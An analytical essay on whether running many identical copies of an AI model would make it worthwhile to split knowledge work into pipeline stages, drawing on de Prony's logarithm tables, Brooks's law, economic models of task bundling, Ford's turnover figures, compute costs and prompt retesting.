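# Whether copyable AI workers remove the frictions that keep knowledge work integrated

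## What would an assembly line for knowledge work be?

Division of labour means splitting a job that one worker could do alone among several. A factory assembly line takes this far, with each worker repeating one small operation and passing the piece along. People who do knowledge work, which produces information or decisions (research, design, law, software), mostly still carry a job through many of its steps. Firms can now run thousands of copies of one AI model without recruiting or training each copy. Whether that makes it worthwhile to divide knowledge work into small pieces depends on why firms have mostly not done so already.

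### De Prony's logarithm tables

The clearest early attempt at such a line used human workers. In the early 1790s France was converting its weights and measures to decimal units, along with the division of the circle, so surveyors and astronomers needed new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions. These long lists of numbers let them replace multiplication with addition. The job went to Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran the national land survey office. By his own account, he took his plan from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory and resolved to make logarithms the way others made pins. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, reconstructed the project from the archives. Work ran from 1793 to around the middle of 1796 and produced seventeen large volumes of tables, which were never printed.

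De Prony split the staff into three tiers. At the top, five or six mathematicians, including Adrien-Marie Legendre, chose the formulae and decided how many digits to carry. Below them, a few calculators who knew calculus turned the formulae into starting numbers, entered these on blank sheets, and checked the sheets when they came back. The largest group, the computers (the word then meant people), filled in the sheets using only addition and subtraction.

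They could manage with so little because of the method of differences. The formula x² + x + 41, which the English mathematician Charles Babbage later used to demonstrate a calculating machine, shows how it works. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the formula gives 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61. The gaps between these numbers are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so each gap is 2 more than the one before. A person given only the first entry (41), the first gap (2) and the constant increase (2) can extend the table indefinitely by adding the gap to the latest entry, adding 2 to the gap, and repeating, without knowing the formula or even that there is one.

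With logarithms, taking gaps between gaps never gives an exactly constant result, but it eventually gives one so nearly constant over a short stretch of the table that the same procedure yields the right digits. De Prony's logarithm tables used five levels of gaps, and the calculators supplied fresh starting numbers every two hundred entries. Each new logarithm took a computer about five additions or subtractions. Roegel cites an estimate of 900 to 1,000 such operations in a day's work, or around 200 logarithms.

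In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, Babbage wrote that de Prony had employed sixty to eighty human computers and that a machine could cut the whole staff from ninety-six to twelve. Based on the payrolls, Roegel thinks de Prony never had more than twenty or twenty-five computers at once, so the machine would have saved less than Babbage supposed. Babbage's broader conclusion doesn't depend on the headcount. He held that dividing mental labour saves time just as dividing manual labour does, and that it lets an employer pay for advanced skill only in the steps that need it. In *A Model of the Babbage Firm*, Gans (2025) calls the work of the three tiers routing, formulation and computation, and notes that calculating machines eliminated only the computation.

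### Stages, hand-offs and interdependence

De Prony's organisation was a pipeline, a sequence of stages with a different worker at each. A stage is one bounded piece of the job, with a defined input and output. A hand-off is the passing of unfinished work from one worker to another, as when a calculator gave a prepared sheet to a computer. In integrated work, by contrast, one person or a small team takes the job through most of its steps. For example, a lawyer might interview the client, research the law and draft the contract.

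An artisan who performs every step of a job also coordinates the steps, usually without noticing. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, observes that a firm that divides the job has to build this coordination into the hand-offs between workers. Each worker's output must be standard enough for the next worker to know what to expect, and it must arrive at a predictable time. De Prony's sheets met the requirement for standard output well, since a column of numbers and differences means the same thing to everyone. But Roegel found that the instructions left a good deal unspecified, and suspects that de Prony realised this too late.

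How much coordination a job needs depends on its interdependence, meaning how much the right choice in one part depends on choices made in the others. The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967), and organisation theorists still use them.

Pooled interdependence is the loosest kind. Each unit works from its own inputs and contributes separately to the total, as when three copywriters produce an email, a web page and a poster for the same campaign. Shared rules, such as a style guide, are enough to keep the results consistent.

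Under sequential interdependence, one unit's output is the next unit's input. For example, a customer's complaint goes from the front desk to a technician and, if the technician can't solve it, to an engineer. Someone has to plan the order and timing, but the engineer's work doesn't require the front desk to redo anything.

In the reciprocal kind, work goes back and forth. When departments draw up an annual budget, every sum one claims leaves less for the rest, so each must revise its plans in light of the others'. Thompson called this way of coordinating mutual adjustment, and *When Coordination Is Avoidable* (Ju, 2026) describes it as the most resource-intensive form of coordination.

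Thompson's scheme ranks the three kinds of interdependence but does not measure them. Victor and Blackburn (1987) objected in *Interdependence* that managers cannot use it to judge whether three pooled links amount to more or less than one reciprocal link. They proposed an index from zero to one that measures how far other units' actions determine a unit's results. The ranking is still enough to show where to divide work. Thompson proposed that organisations first put reciprocally dependent jobs together in a local group with some autonomy, then group sequentially dependent jobs, and only then group people by the similarity of their work. *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists his propositions in full. A pipeline built on that advice would divide the work at points where it flows one way.

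Office work that is supposed to flow in one direction often doesn't in practice. Ju distinguishes feedback that adds to earlier work from feedback that retracts it. A reviewer who attaches further information to a draft leaves the earlier work intact. But if the reviewer sends the draft back for rewriting, as happens constantly in code review and editing, the later stage has overturned the earlier one and the two need to coordinate.

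### What is in a copy of an AI worker

An AI model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are identical in every copy. An instance is one running copy, so a firm that wants fifty AI workers can start fifty instances of the same model. *The Era of Agentic Organization* (2025) treats agents that share weights as different instances of one model, running at the same time.

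Instances do not automatically share context, which is the information an instance has for a particular job: its instructions, the documents, the earlier steps and the reasons for them. Context is text, and providers charge for each token (a chunk of text, often shorter than a word) that a model reads or writes. Every new instance has the model's weights, but someone has to send it the context and pay for the tokens.

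A new employee lacks both the firm's particular skills and knowledge of the current job. A new AI instance starts with all the skills of the other instances but knows nothing about the job. But a firm can copy a context to it word for word, which nobody can do with a colleague's memory.

Suppose a legal matter has a 50,000-token file. An AI instance that handles the whole matter needs the file once. If the firm instead splits the work into ten stages that each need the whole file, it must supply the file ten times, or 500,000 tokens before any discount for repeated text. The firm could pass along a summary instead, but whoever writes it must guess what the later stages will need. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore advises managers who are offered an "AI team" to ask where each agent's context ends and what evidence passes between agents.

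Ju tested agents that shared the same weights but not the same context, using ten office tasks and three models, with ten runs of each combination. In one condition, each agent received only the description of its own sub-task, and the outputs were simply joined. In the other, an orchestrator (an agent that splits a job, assigns the pieces and combines the results) passed intermediate work between agents and settled conflicts.

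Without coordination, the four pooled tasks, which included marketing content and a security audit, produced valid results in 90 to 100% of runs. Ticket escalation, a sequential task, produced valid results in 60 to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The four tasks in which agents shared one limited resource, such as a budget or a headcount, failed every time with all three models. Coordination fixed most of those failures but used 2.3 to 4.4 times as many tokens. The models Ju tested are well behind the best of late 2026, but without coordination a stronger model still could not have seen what the other agents had claimed.

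Ju also tried to estimate how common each situation is. Of 65 standard business workflows, 48 could reach a correct result with no coordination beyond, at most, delivery in the right order. For 13,417 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, the share was 42%. These figures depend on how one divides the task. When Ju reclassified ten of the workflows under other reasonable assumptions, three changed category. The figures also cover only correctness, and three pieces of marketing copy can all be valid but still read as if they came from different companies.

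### Pipelines and parallel generalists

A firm can employ many copies of a model without building a pipeline. Suppose it wants twelve country reports, each of which takes one hour of research, one of analysis, one of drafting and one of checking. With four instances, it could build a pipeline in which one instance researches all twelve countries, another analyses them, and so on. Or it could have each instance produce three reports from beginning to end. In the second case, the instances are parallel generalists. Each does integrated work, and the interdependence between them is pooled.

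If everyone works at the same speed throughout, the generalists finish sooner. They take twelve hours, with no hand-offs until someone binds the reports together. The line finishes its first report after four hours and another every hour after that, so it takes fifteen hours and thirty-six hand-offs. On a longer run of reports, the line would still finish three hours later, which matters less as the total time grows, but every report would still need three hand-offs. The line is therefore worthwhile only if narrower work makes the stages faster, cheaper or better.

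People easily confuse dividing work into stages with having many workers do the same task side by side, because both put many workers on one project and many projects mix them. De Prony's project had three stages, but most of its staff worked side by side in the last one. Roegel notes that it did not exactly copy the pin factory, where each worker had a different operation, because some twenty human computers all did the same kind of sum on different sheets. Some recent AI systems are designed to handle the two arrangements separately. ORCH, the system in *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026), sends firefighters or bulldozers to different trees at the same time when the work is pooled, and uses a "vertical manager" to track milestones and hand-offs when one activity must precede another. A large number of agents on a project is therefore weak evidence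 that anyone has divided the thinking into stages.

### Barriers in the worker and barriers in the work

The sociologist Michelle Jackson argues in *The Division of Rationalized Labor* (2025) that occupations across much of the economy have taken on a wider variety of tasks in recent decades. Smith and his successors had expected jobs to keep getting narrower. Even wire drawers, whose trade Smith would have known from the pin factory, now have sixteen key tasks in O\*NET, including stock-keeping, product testing and minor repairs.

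Some of the limits on specialisation come from the workers, as de Prony's files show. In September 1795 a human computer named Louis Saget wrote that he produced 200 logarithms a day and earned 2,600 francs while others got 3,400; de Prony raised him to 3,000. That December, de Prony asked the authorities not to conscript his staff. A firm does not have to negotiate pay with an instance of a model, and if one stops running, the firm can start another with the same weights.

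The gaps that Roegel found in de Prony's instructions lay in the work itself, so twenty identical human computers would have faced them just as twenty different ones did. Reciprocal interdependence is also a property of the job, whoever does it. Other barriers are harder to classify. A hand-off between two people, for example, is slow partly because they have different training and partly because one knows things about the job that the other does not, and copying a model removes only the difference in training. The case for fine-grained pipelines of AI workers depends on how much of the difficulty of dividing knowledge work would remain if every worker were the same.

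## Why do firms keep most knowledge work undivided?

Economists think of a job as a bundle of tasks that a firm could group differently. In the theories that *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) cites, the boundaries between jobs depend on a tradeoff between the productivity gained when people do narrower work and the time and money needed to fit their separate pieces together. The theories differ on why fitting the pieces together takes time and money.

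### A gain and a cost that both grow with the team

Adam Smith held that the size of the market limits the division of labour, since a small town cannot keep a narrow specialist busy. Becker and Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually the tighter limit. A large city has plenty of paediatricians with nearly the same skills, who could each specialise in a few childhood diseases. Most don't, because parents often cannot tell what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several specialists to find out.

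In Becker and Murphy's model, a product requires a very large number of tasks, and leaving any one undone stops production. A team of n workers splits the tasks evenly, so each takes a fraction w = 1/n of them. The workers start out identical. Each divides a fixed amount of time between learning tasks and performing them, so a worker with fewer tasks can learn each one better. Before coordination costs, output per worker is

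B(H, n) = AHᵞnᶿ

Here H is the general knowledge each worker brings, for instance from school, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly that knowledge raises output. A is the level of technology. θ (theta) measures how much a worker gains from time spent learning a particular task. If θ = ½, quadrupling the team doubles each worker's output.

Against this gain, Becker and Murphy set a coordination cost per worker, C(n), which also rises with n. In their worked version C(n) = λnᵝ, where λ (lambda) sets the level of the cost and β (beta) sets how steeply it climbs. Net output per worker, y, is then

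y = AHᵞnᶿ − λnᵝ, with β > θ > 0

One more worker adds about θAHᵞnᶿ⁻¹ to the gain and βλnᵝ⁻¹ to the cost, and the team should grow until these are equal. The best team size, n\*, is therefore θAHᵞ/(βλ) raised to the power 1/(β − θ).

Suppose AHᵞ is 12 reports a month, θ is ½, β is 1 and λ is 2. Then y = 12√n − 2n, and n\* = (½ × 12 ÷ 2)² = 9.

| Team size (n) | Gain per worker (12√n) | Coordination cost per worker (2n) | Net output per worker (y) |
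|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| 16 | 48 | 32 | 16 |
| 36 | 72 | 72 | 0 |

Halving λ from 2 to 1 would raise the best team size from 9 to 36, while tripling it to 6 would reduce the best size to one. If θ were zero, workers would learn nothing useful by concentrating on a few tasks, so each extra worker would add cost without any gain, and one worker would again do best. This case is relevant to instances of one model because their weights stay the same however often they repeat a stage.

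The model also predicts that people specialise more as knowledge grows, because a higher H raises the return to learning a narrow task. Becker and Murphy report that probably no more than 15% of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, against more than 75% in the United States when they wrote. But medicine has divided mostly by subject, so a liver specialist still examines the patient, orders tests, makes the diagnosis and chooses the treatment, which is integrated work in a narrower field. Historians also choose longer, more self-contained periods, because covering only a few years would make them more expert but require them to coordinate with whoever covered the years before and after.

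Scientists go further and divide the work within single projects. In *Scientists are more specialized in larger and interdisciplinary teams* (2020), Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler compared author contribution statements from 12,964 articles and found that scientists in bigger teams have narrower roles. This fits w = 1/n, but it doesn't show what limits team size.

Becker and Murphy's formula doesn't show where to divide a job, because it treats every task as equally interdependent with the rest. It also combines different kinds of coordination costs into a single number, λ. Two of the costs they list, workers shirking because they receive a small share of the result and workers holding up production to demand more, require conflicting interests. Two others, poor coordination and misleading messages, can arise among people who all want the same thing. Predicting how copying would change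 λ therefore requires a separate theory of each cost.

### Counting the channels

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, a 1960s IBM operating system that occupied more than a thousand people at its peak. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) splits the burden of adding people to a project into training and communication. Every newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan of work, so the total training effort grows in proportion to the number of workers. Communication grows faster, because if each part of the job must be coordinated separately with every other part, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten workers form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500.

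The number of pairs per worker is (n − 1)/2, which rises by 1/2 with each worker added. In Becker and Murphy's terms, that is a cost per worker with β close to 1, as in the table above. This is the worst case, in which every pair needs a channel. People reaping wheat need no channels, and a team whose members all report to one coordinator needs only n − 1, as long as the coordinator can keep up.

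Brooks gives an example of both burdens. Three programmers have four months to do a job estimated at twelve person-months (one person working for one month each). After two months they have finished only the first quarter, so nine person-months remain, and the manager adds two people. One of the experienced programmers spends the third month training them, so only two people make progress. With a month to go, the five trained programmers have at least seven person-months of work left. Brooks generalised this into what he called Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

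If the two newcomers had been exact copies of a programmer already on the project, memory included, they would have needed no training. The five workers would then have had ten person-months to do nine person-months of work. But the extra person-month would have had to cover redividing the job from three parts into five, redoing any work lost in the process, and extra testing.

The evidence for Brooks's law outside such examples is suggestive. Researchers have disagreed about whether larger software teams are less productive, and some have found that output rises faster than team size. To find out why results differ, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, studied a very large set of projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and found that productivity fell as teams grew. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated their central analysis with four different software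 tools and found a negative relationship each time. But these are correlations, and large open-source projects also attract people who contribute only once or twice, which would lower average output even if communication took no time or effort.

Brooks also wanted to keep design in few hands because programmers differ widely in ability. He cites a study of experienced programmers in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst. He therefore adopted a proposal by the computer scientist Harlan Mills to organise a programming team like a surgical team. One chief programmer specifies, designs, writes, tests and documents the program, supported by nine others, including a deputy, an editor, a tester and someone who builds tools. Brooks liked the arrangement because ten people could work on the problem while the system remained the product of one mind, or at most two.

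A firm that could copy its best programmer would no longer need to ration that person's time. The other reason for using a surgical team would remain, because two copies designing separate halves of a system can make incompatible choices.

Checking limits the benefit of extra workers too. Brooks's rule of thumb is to allow a third of a software schedule for planning, a sixth for writing code and half for testing. Even if extra programmers made writing the code instant, five-sixths of the schedule would remain. Testing is hard to share out because a programmer often has to fix one fault before the next one shows.

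### Adapting to what only one worker knows

Kodak once had teams design the parts of a camera simultaneously from a common basic plan. Each team made changes along the way, often improvements, without telling the others, and the finished parts usually did not fit together. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) takes this example from a management book and builds a model around the problem. In the model, the problem arises even though every worker chooses whatever is best for the organisation as a whole. The working-paper version, *The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos, 2003), states that incentives play no role.

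In the model, an organisation has n tasks and gives t of them to each worker (n was the number of workers in Becker and Murphy's model, and β also has a new meaning here). Each task has a local condition that only the worker in charge can see, such as a customer's unusual requirement. That worker wants to adapt the task to the condition, but the other tasks have to match what he or she does. A worker who does two tasks can match them perfectly. If a colleague does the other task, the worker sends the colleague a message. The colleague understands it with probability p, and otherwise it is useless.

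The parameter φ (phi) measures how much adapting to local conditions matters, and β measures interdependence, meaning how much a mismatch between tasks costs. When a local condition differs from what everyone expected, the worker's best response is to adjust by only a fraction of the difference:

φ / [φ + β(n − t)(1 − p)]

The fraction is 1 if tasks are independent (β = 0), if one worker holds them all (t = n) or if every message gets through (p = 1). Otherwise workers limit how much they adapt, because a change that suits their own task would surprise the people in charge of the others. The organisation then chooses how many tasks to give each worker (t). Broader jobs allow more adaptation but raise labour costs, because workers who do more kinds of task are less practised at each.

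One of Dessein and Santos's examples has twelve tasks, no communication (p = 0) and a modest value of adaptation (φ = 0.23). Their formulae give these results as interdependence rises:

| Interdependence (β) | Best number of tasks per worker (t) | Number of workers | Share of a local surprise that workers adjust to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12 | 100% |
| 0.02 | 4 | 3 | 59% |
| 0.03 | 6 | 2 | 56% |
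| 0.05 | 4 | 3 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 12 | 9% |

With no interdependence, twelve specialists can each do as they see fit. As interdependence (β) rises to 0.03, mismatches do more harm, and the organisation responds by giving each worker six tasks. This matches Becker and Murphy's prediction that higher coordination costs reduce specialisation. Beyond that point, the organisation does better by telling workers to stick to the plan and ignore most of what they see locally. Because workers are then predictable, they need little coordination, and narrow jobs become worthwhile again. Dessein and Santos give the assembly line as an example, with its extreme interdependence, extreme specialisation and tightly scripted movements. De Prony's human computers also fit, since nothing a computer noticed at his desk was a reason to do the sums differently.

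Jobs become narrow again only if ignoring local conditions does little harm. In the same example with φ = 1.45, jobs only get broader as interdependence rises, until one worker does all twelve tasks. Firms therefore have a more exact reason than interdependence alone to keep research, design or legal work whole. The parts depend on one another, and people learn things while doing each part that should change how they do it. For example, a lawyer who finds an unusual clause halfway through a contract cannot sensibly carry on as planned.

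Better communication doesn't always favour specialists either. In a second example (φ = 3, β = 1 and a different labour cost), the formulae give each worker one task when no message gets through, four when half do, and one again when 95% do. A modest improvement makes it worthwhile to let people adapt, but this creates new mismatches, which broad jobs limit. The organisation can have both adaptation and narrow jobs only when communication is nearly perfect. If sharing weights helped AI instances understand one another somewhat better than people do, the model could therefore predict broader jobs for them.

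Dessein and Santos offer the model as an explanation for a trend that puzzled economists in the 1990s. Information technology was making coordination easier, yet many firms were moving to broader jobs and more teamwork. There is less direct evidence that strong interdependence can go with narrow jobs. They cite a comparison of Japanese and American firms in which specialisation rose with interdependence, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%.

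### Reconstructing earlier work and learning from it

Each message in Dessein and Santos's model conveys one fact about one task, but much knowledge work requires the next worker to understand a whole history of earlier work. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) treats this as the main drawback of splitting a job, because each worker who receives unfinished work must reconstruct that history. But as Babbage pointed out, a firm that keeps the job whole must pay the wage of its most expert task throughout. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes much the same trade-off, in which a broader job removes a hand-off but the firm pays for skill that sits idle.

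Suppose a lawyer costs $200 an hour and a paralegal $50, and a contract needs four hours of routine drafting. The lawyer could do it for $800 and the paralegal for $200. But the paralegal must first learn what the client wants and why, and the lawyer must later understand the draft. If this takes each of them an hour, splitting the job costs $450 and is worthwhile. If it takes each of them three hours, splitting costs $950, and the lawyer should keep the drafting. The two arrangements cost the same at 2.4 hours each.

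Gans concludes that AI can move the boundaries between jobs without automating any task, merely by reducing the loss of context. Using a team of identical instances also removes the wage savings from dividing work, because two copies of one model cost the same per token. A copy that takes over the drafting still has to read the earlier work.

In *Workflows and Automation* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell proposes instead that firms bundle tasks because performing one makes a worker better at related ones. His example, in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), is a programmer who spends half the time writing code and half debugging it. People find faults faster in code they wrote themselves, which would explain why "coder" and "debugger" are not separate occupations.

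A programmer who spends four hours writing code and four hours debugging it finishes in eight. If an AI model writes the code and the programmer is half as productive at debugging unfamiliar code, the debugging takes eight hours and the programmer saves no time. If a second person writes the code instead, the firm pays for twelve hours of work rather than eight, because the writing still takes four hours and the debugging takes eight.

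Trammell saw support for this in an experiment by Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin, which Anthropic has described. Four participants who left all the coding to AI finished fastest. Another four, who started with a question or two and ended up delegating everything, scored poorly on a quiz about the concepts involved. The experiment suggests that people understand less of what they didn't write, but the groups were tiny, and a quiz score doesn't measure time spent debugging.

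Gans's and Trammell's accounts differ on how much documentation would help a firm split a job. If the difficulty is reconstructing earlier work, a good enough record of it should make the job easier to split. If people learn things by doing the work that they can't write down, the next worker will be slower even with an excellent record. Either mechanism could produce what Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, call a strong bundle, a job whose tasks a firm cannot reassign independently.

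### Sorting the barriers

The table provisionally sorts the barriers to dividing knowledge work, based on these explanations. It labels barriers that come from the worker "human", those that come from the work "structural", and those that come from both "mixed". The last column is a hypothesis about workers who are all copies of one model. It would be wrong if, for example, copies worked at cross purposes or needed no time to take over each other's work.

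| Barrier | Type | How it discourages splitting a job | What should happen with copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Human | Each narrow post needs its own recruit | It disappears |
| Training | Mixed | Newcomers must learn the trade and then the project | They know the trade already but still need the project explained |
| Motivation | Human | People with a small share in the result may shirk or bargain for more | It disappears if the copies pursue the same goal |
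| Turnover | Human | One departure can stop every later stage | It disappears if the firm has saved the context |
| Skill variance | Human | One weak worker can spoil the work of the rest | It disappears, along with the need to ration the best worker's time |
| Interdependence | Structural | A choice in one stage can undo choices in others | It remains |
| Context | Mixed | The next worker must reconstruct the earlier work and may lack what its author learned by doing it | Copying the record is easy, but reading it costs tokens and it may be incomplete |
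| Verification | Structural | Someone must check the pieces and then check that they work together | It remains |

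## Which costs of human staffing does copying remove?

Henry Ford's car factory in Detroit provides unusually good figures on the staffing costs of dividing work into small tasks. Between 1908 and 1913 the company stopped relying on skilled craftsmen and gave most workers a few simple operations each on a single car model, the Model T. *Ford's Five-Dollar Day*, a short history by The Henry Ford, a Michigan museum, reports that experiments in 1913 and 1914 cut the time needed to build a car from 12½ hours to 93 minutes.

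### Ford's labour problems

In 1913 Ford had to hire 50,448 men to maintain an average workforce of 13,623 (Raff and Summers 1986, *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*). Its annual turnover was 370%, when 200% was common in Detroit. About 10% of the workers were absent on any given day, so 1,300 or 1,400 replacements had to do jobs that were new to them.

Absences disrupt longer lines more often. If each stage needs one worker, and each worker independently has a 10% chance of being away, a three-stage line is fully staffed on 73% of days and a ten-stage line on 35%.

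Ford could cope with turnover because the jobs were easy to learn. A Yale student who worked there one summer reported that most took five to ten minutes to master. He was writing about a later period, but the methods had hardly changed. Raff and Summers put the whole cost of training and breaking in a new worker at about $30, or a week's pay, and consider that a generous estimate.

In January 1914 Ford raised the minimum daily pay of workers who qualified from about $2.34 to $5 and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. Turnover fell to 54% that year and 16% the next, although a recession may explain up to half of the first drop. To see whether the savings on training justified the raise, Raff and Summers write the daily cost of a worker as

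C = w + (i + q)T

Here w is the wage, i the interest rate, q the share of workers who leave each day and T the cost of training a replacement. Daily interest is negligible. After allowing for the recession, they find that q fell by 0.52 percentage points, which saved 0.0052 × $30, or about 16 cents per worker per day, around 6% of the raise.

The calculation leaves out other costs of turnover, such as sabotage by unhappy workers and not knowing how many people would turn up. But Ford also got more work out of the people who stayed. One foreman recalled that management wanted twice as much work for twice the wages, so the foremen sped up the lines. A later article, *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (Raff 1988), argues that the company was sharing its profits because it feared collective action by its workers. Under either explanation, Ford was mostly paying workers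 to cooperate.

### Hiring and training

Hiring and training would be more expensive for a firm that divided knowledge work as finely as Ford divided manufacturing than they were for Ford. Ford preferred machine operators with no experience, and had a long line of applicants outside the plant even before the raise. A laboratory or law firm would have to find someone with the right specialist knowledge for each narrow post, then explain the project to every recruit.

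The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that people often say a new employee takes six months or more to become a net gain. If that means replacing someone costs half a year's pay, a firm with 20% annual turnover would spend just over five weeks' pay per position each year. Ford, with 370% turnover but a training cost of one week's pay, spent less than four weeks' pay.

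Copying could remove most of this cost. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), Patel argues that the speed of hiring and training talented people severely limits firms today. An AI firm could copy its best engineer with all of that engineer's skill, judgement and tacit knowledge. Because it would pay for training only once, it could afford to train its workers far more. A $10 million training programme is absurd for one employee, but spread over 10,000 copies it costs $1,000 each. Patel imagines workers with doctorates in every relevant field and a close knowledge of every system the company uses.

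He extends the argument to teams. If a small group works exceptionally well together, a firm could copy the whole group and use it on a thousand projects. For a pipeline, this would mean getting one set of stages to work and then duplicating it, without assembling a new team each time.

Patel is only 25% confident that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He is writing about future AI that can do basically anything a person can, and he assumes that copies have no conflicts of interest and lose almost no information when they communicate.

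Current models fall short of his picture on training. Copying a model reproduces what it learned before release, but what an instance learns on the job stays in its context. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers don't keep training a model as it works because adjusting the weights to store something new tends to overwrite what they already hold. In his 2026 essay, Patel complains that AI companies are therefore wasting their most valuable data.

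AI instances may start to learn on the job. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describes a paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a model that adjusts its own weights. They tested it by having it repair a damaged version of itself, which is much easier to check than whether it has learned a client's business. If instances do learn on the job, the firm will have to keep merging what they learn, or they will gradually stop being identical.

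### Paying for compute

Patel accepts that an AI firm would be limited by compute, the processing power needed to run its models. One reader of the 2025 essay replied that this undermines the case for large teams. A firm with a fixed budget can give all its tokens to one instance or split them evenly between two. Two instances might finish in half the time, but they must use some of their tokens to communicate, so one instance is the better choice unless the firm is in a hurry.

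In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks its models could already do. Epoch divided 19 trillion tokens a day by the number of tokens in a day's human work. That number is about 240,000 based on the speed of human thought, but 800,000 to 8 million based on what GPT-5 used on software tasks. The estimate therefore has a wide range, from 400,000 to 300 million workers. Even the highest figure is a finite supply, which all of OpenAI's customers share.

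Compute was scarce for most of 2026. By October, one-year rental contracts for Nvidia's H100 chips cost 60% more than a year earlier, according to the Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026). More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus, so the shortage may be easing. Better models and software also get more work out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists a September 2026 finding that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of about thirteen each year since 2023.

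Cheaper tokens make AI workers more attractive than people, but they don't favour a pipeline over a single instance, because they cut the cost of both in the same proportion. If a pipeline needs three times as many tokens for the same result, it still costs three times as much. But the extra amount shrinks, and may become small enough for a firm to pay it for speed.

### Turnover, boredom and uneven skill

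When one instance in a ten-stage process stops, the firm can replace it from its saved context, so absences don't add up across the stages as they do with people. But the instances usually depend on one provider, so they can all stop at once. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had frequent outages and began to ration use at peak hours, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* (2026).

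It is hard to say how much boredom costs an employer, even at Ford. One labourer joked that if he fitted Nut No. 86 for another 86 days, he would end up in the asylum. Yet when the personnel manager, John R. Lee, investigated in 1913, he blamed long hours, low pay, troubles at home, poor shop conditions and, perhaps above all, bad handling by foremen. He did not list monotony, though other observers mentioned it. Copying should remove whatever cost boredom has, because a new instance can process the ten-thousandth invoice with the same weights that processed the first.

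Uneven skill slows a line of workers more than it slows people working side by side. Suppose nine workers can each handle ten items an hour and the tenth worker can handle eight. Side by side, they process 98 items an hour, 2% fewer than ten equally fast workers. If each of them does one stage of a line, the whole line slows to the tenth worker's pace and output falls by 20%. Copies of one model don't differ in ability, although some stages will still be harder than others.

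Copies of the same AI worker still vary by chance in how well they do a task. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave three OpenAI models sample questions from eleven public tests, asking each model every question ten times. They counted a question as mixed if at least one model answered it correctly between 10% and 90% of the time. Their main study kept only tests on which at least 35% of the questions were mixed, while on several better-known tests the share was 7 to 27%. A firm with fifty identical workers therefore still gets good and bad attempts at the same task, and needs a way to tell them apart.

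### Teaching everyone the protocol

A pipeline also needs a protocol, a set of rules for what each stage passes on, in what form, and when to send work back. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that every member of a human organisation has to learn the protocol, so the effort rises in proportion to the number of people. If every member is the same model, someone can work out the protocol once and use it throughout. Shah concludes that an organisation of AIs can have a much more sophisticated protocol for the same effort.

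Suppose a protocol takes 100 hours to design and 5 hours to teach to each person. A staff of 200 needs 1,100 hours before it can start, which gives the employer a strong reason not to make the rules much more elaborate. With 200 AI instances, the firm needs the 100 hours of design plus the tokens for reading the rules. It could spend 500 hours designing a better protocol and still use fewer hours than the human staff.

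The critic whom Shah was answering granted the point, but said that if the case for dividing AI work depends on it, people should try such protocols on human teams first. Shah's comparison also omits that each new AI instance has to read the rules again, while a person who has learned them remembers them for the next job. The amount of rereading grows with the number of jobs and stages. A firm could train the rules into the weights instead, but would have to repeat the training for the next model.

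### Retesting after a model change

For each stage, someone has to write down what the instance should do and how to tell whether it has succeeded. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing business AI systems, treats a prompt (the written instructions to a model) as a specification that a new model may interpret differently. In its example, a system checks a user's question for safety, classifies what the user wants, rewrites the question, drafts an answer and formats it. When the model changes, the firm has to retest every step.

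The search company Tursio found that prompts written for one model can fail on a newer one. Its product makes 33 model calls, on average, to answer one question about a customer's data. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that the product's prompts passed every test on GPT-4-32k, the model they were written for. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. The newer models misread a data column called TIMES_LATE as a time, for instance, and GPT-4.5-preview sometimes gave its output in a format that the next piece of software couldn't read. With more explicit prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. To prepare for later changes, the company assembled 110 test questions, which still needed checking by hand.

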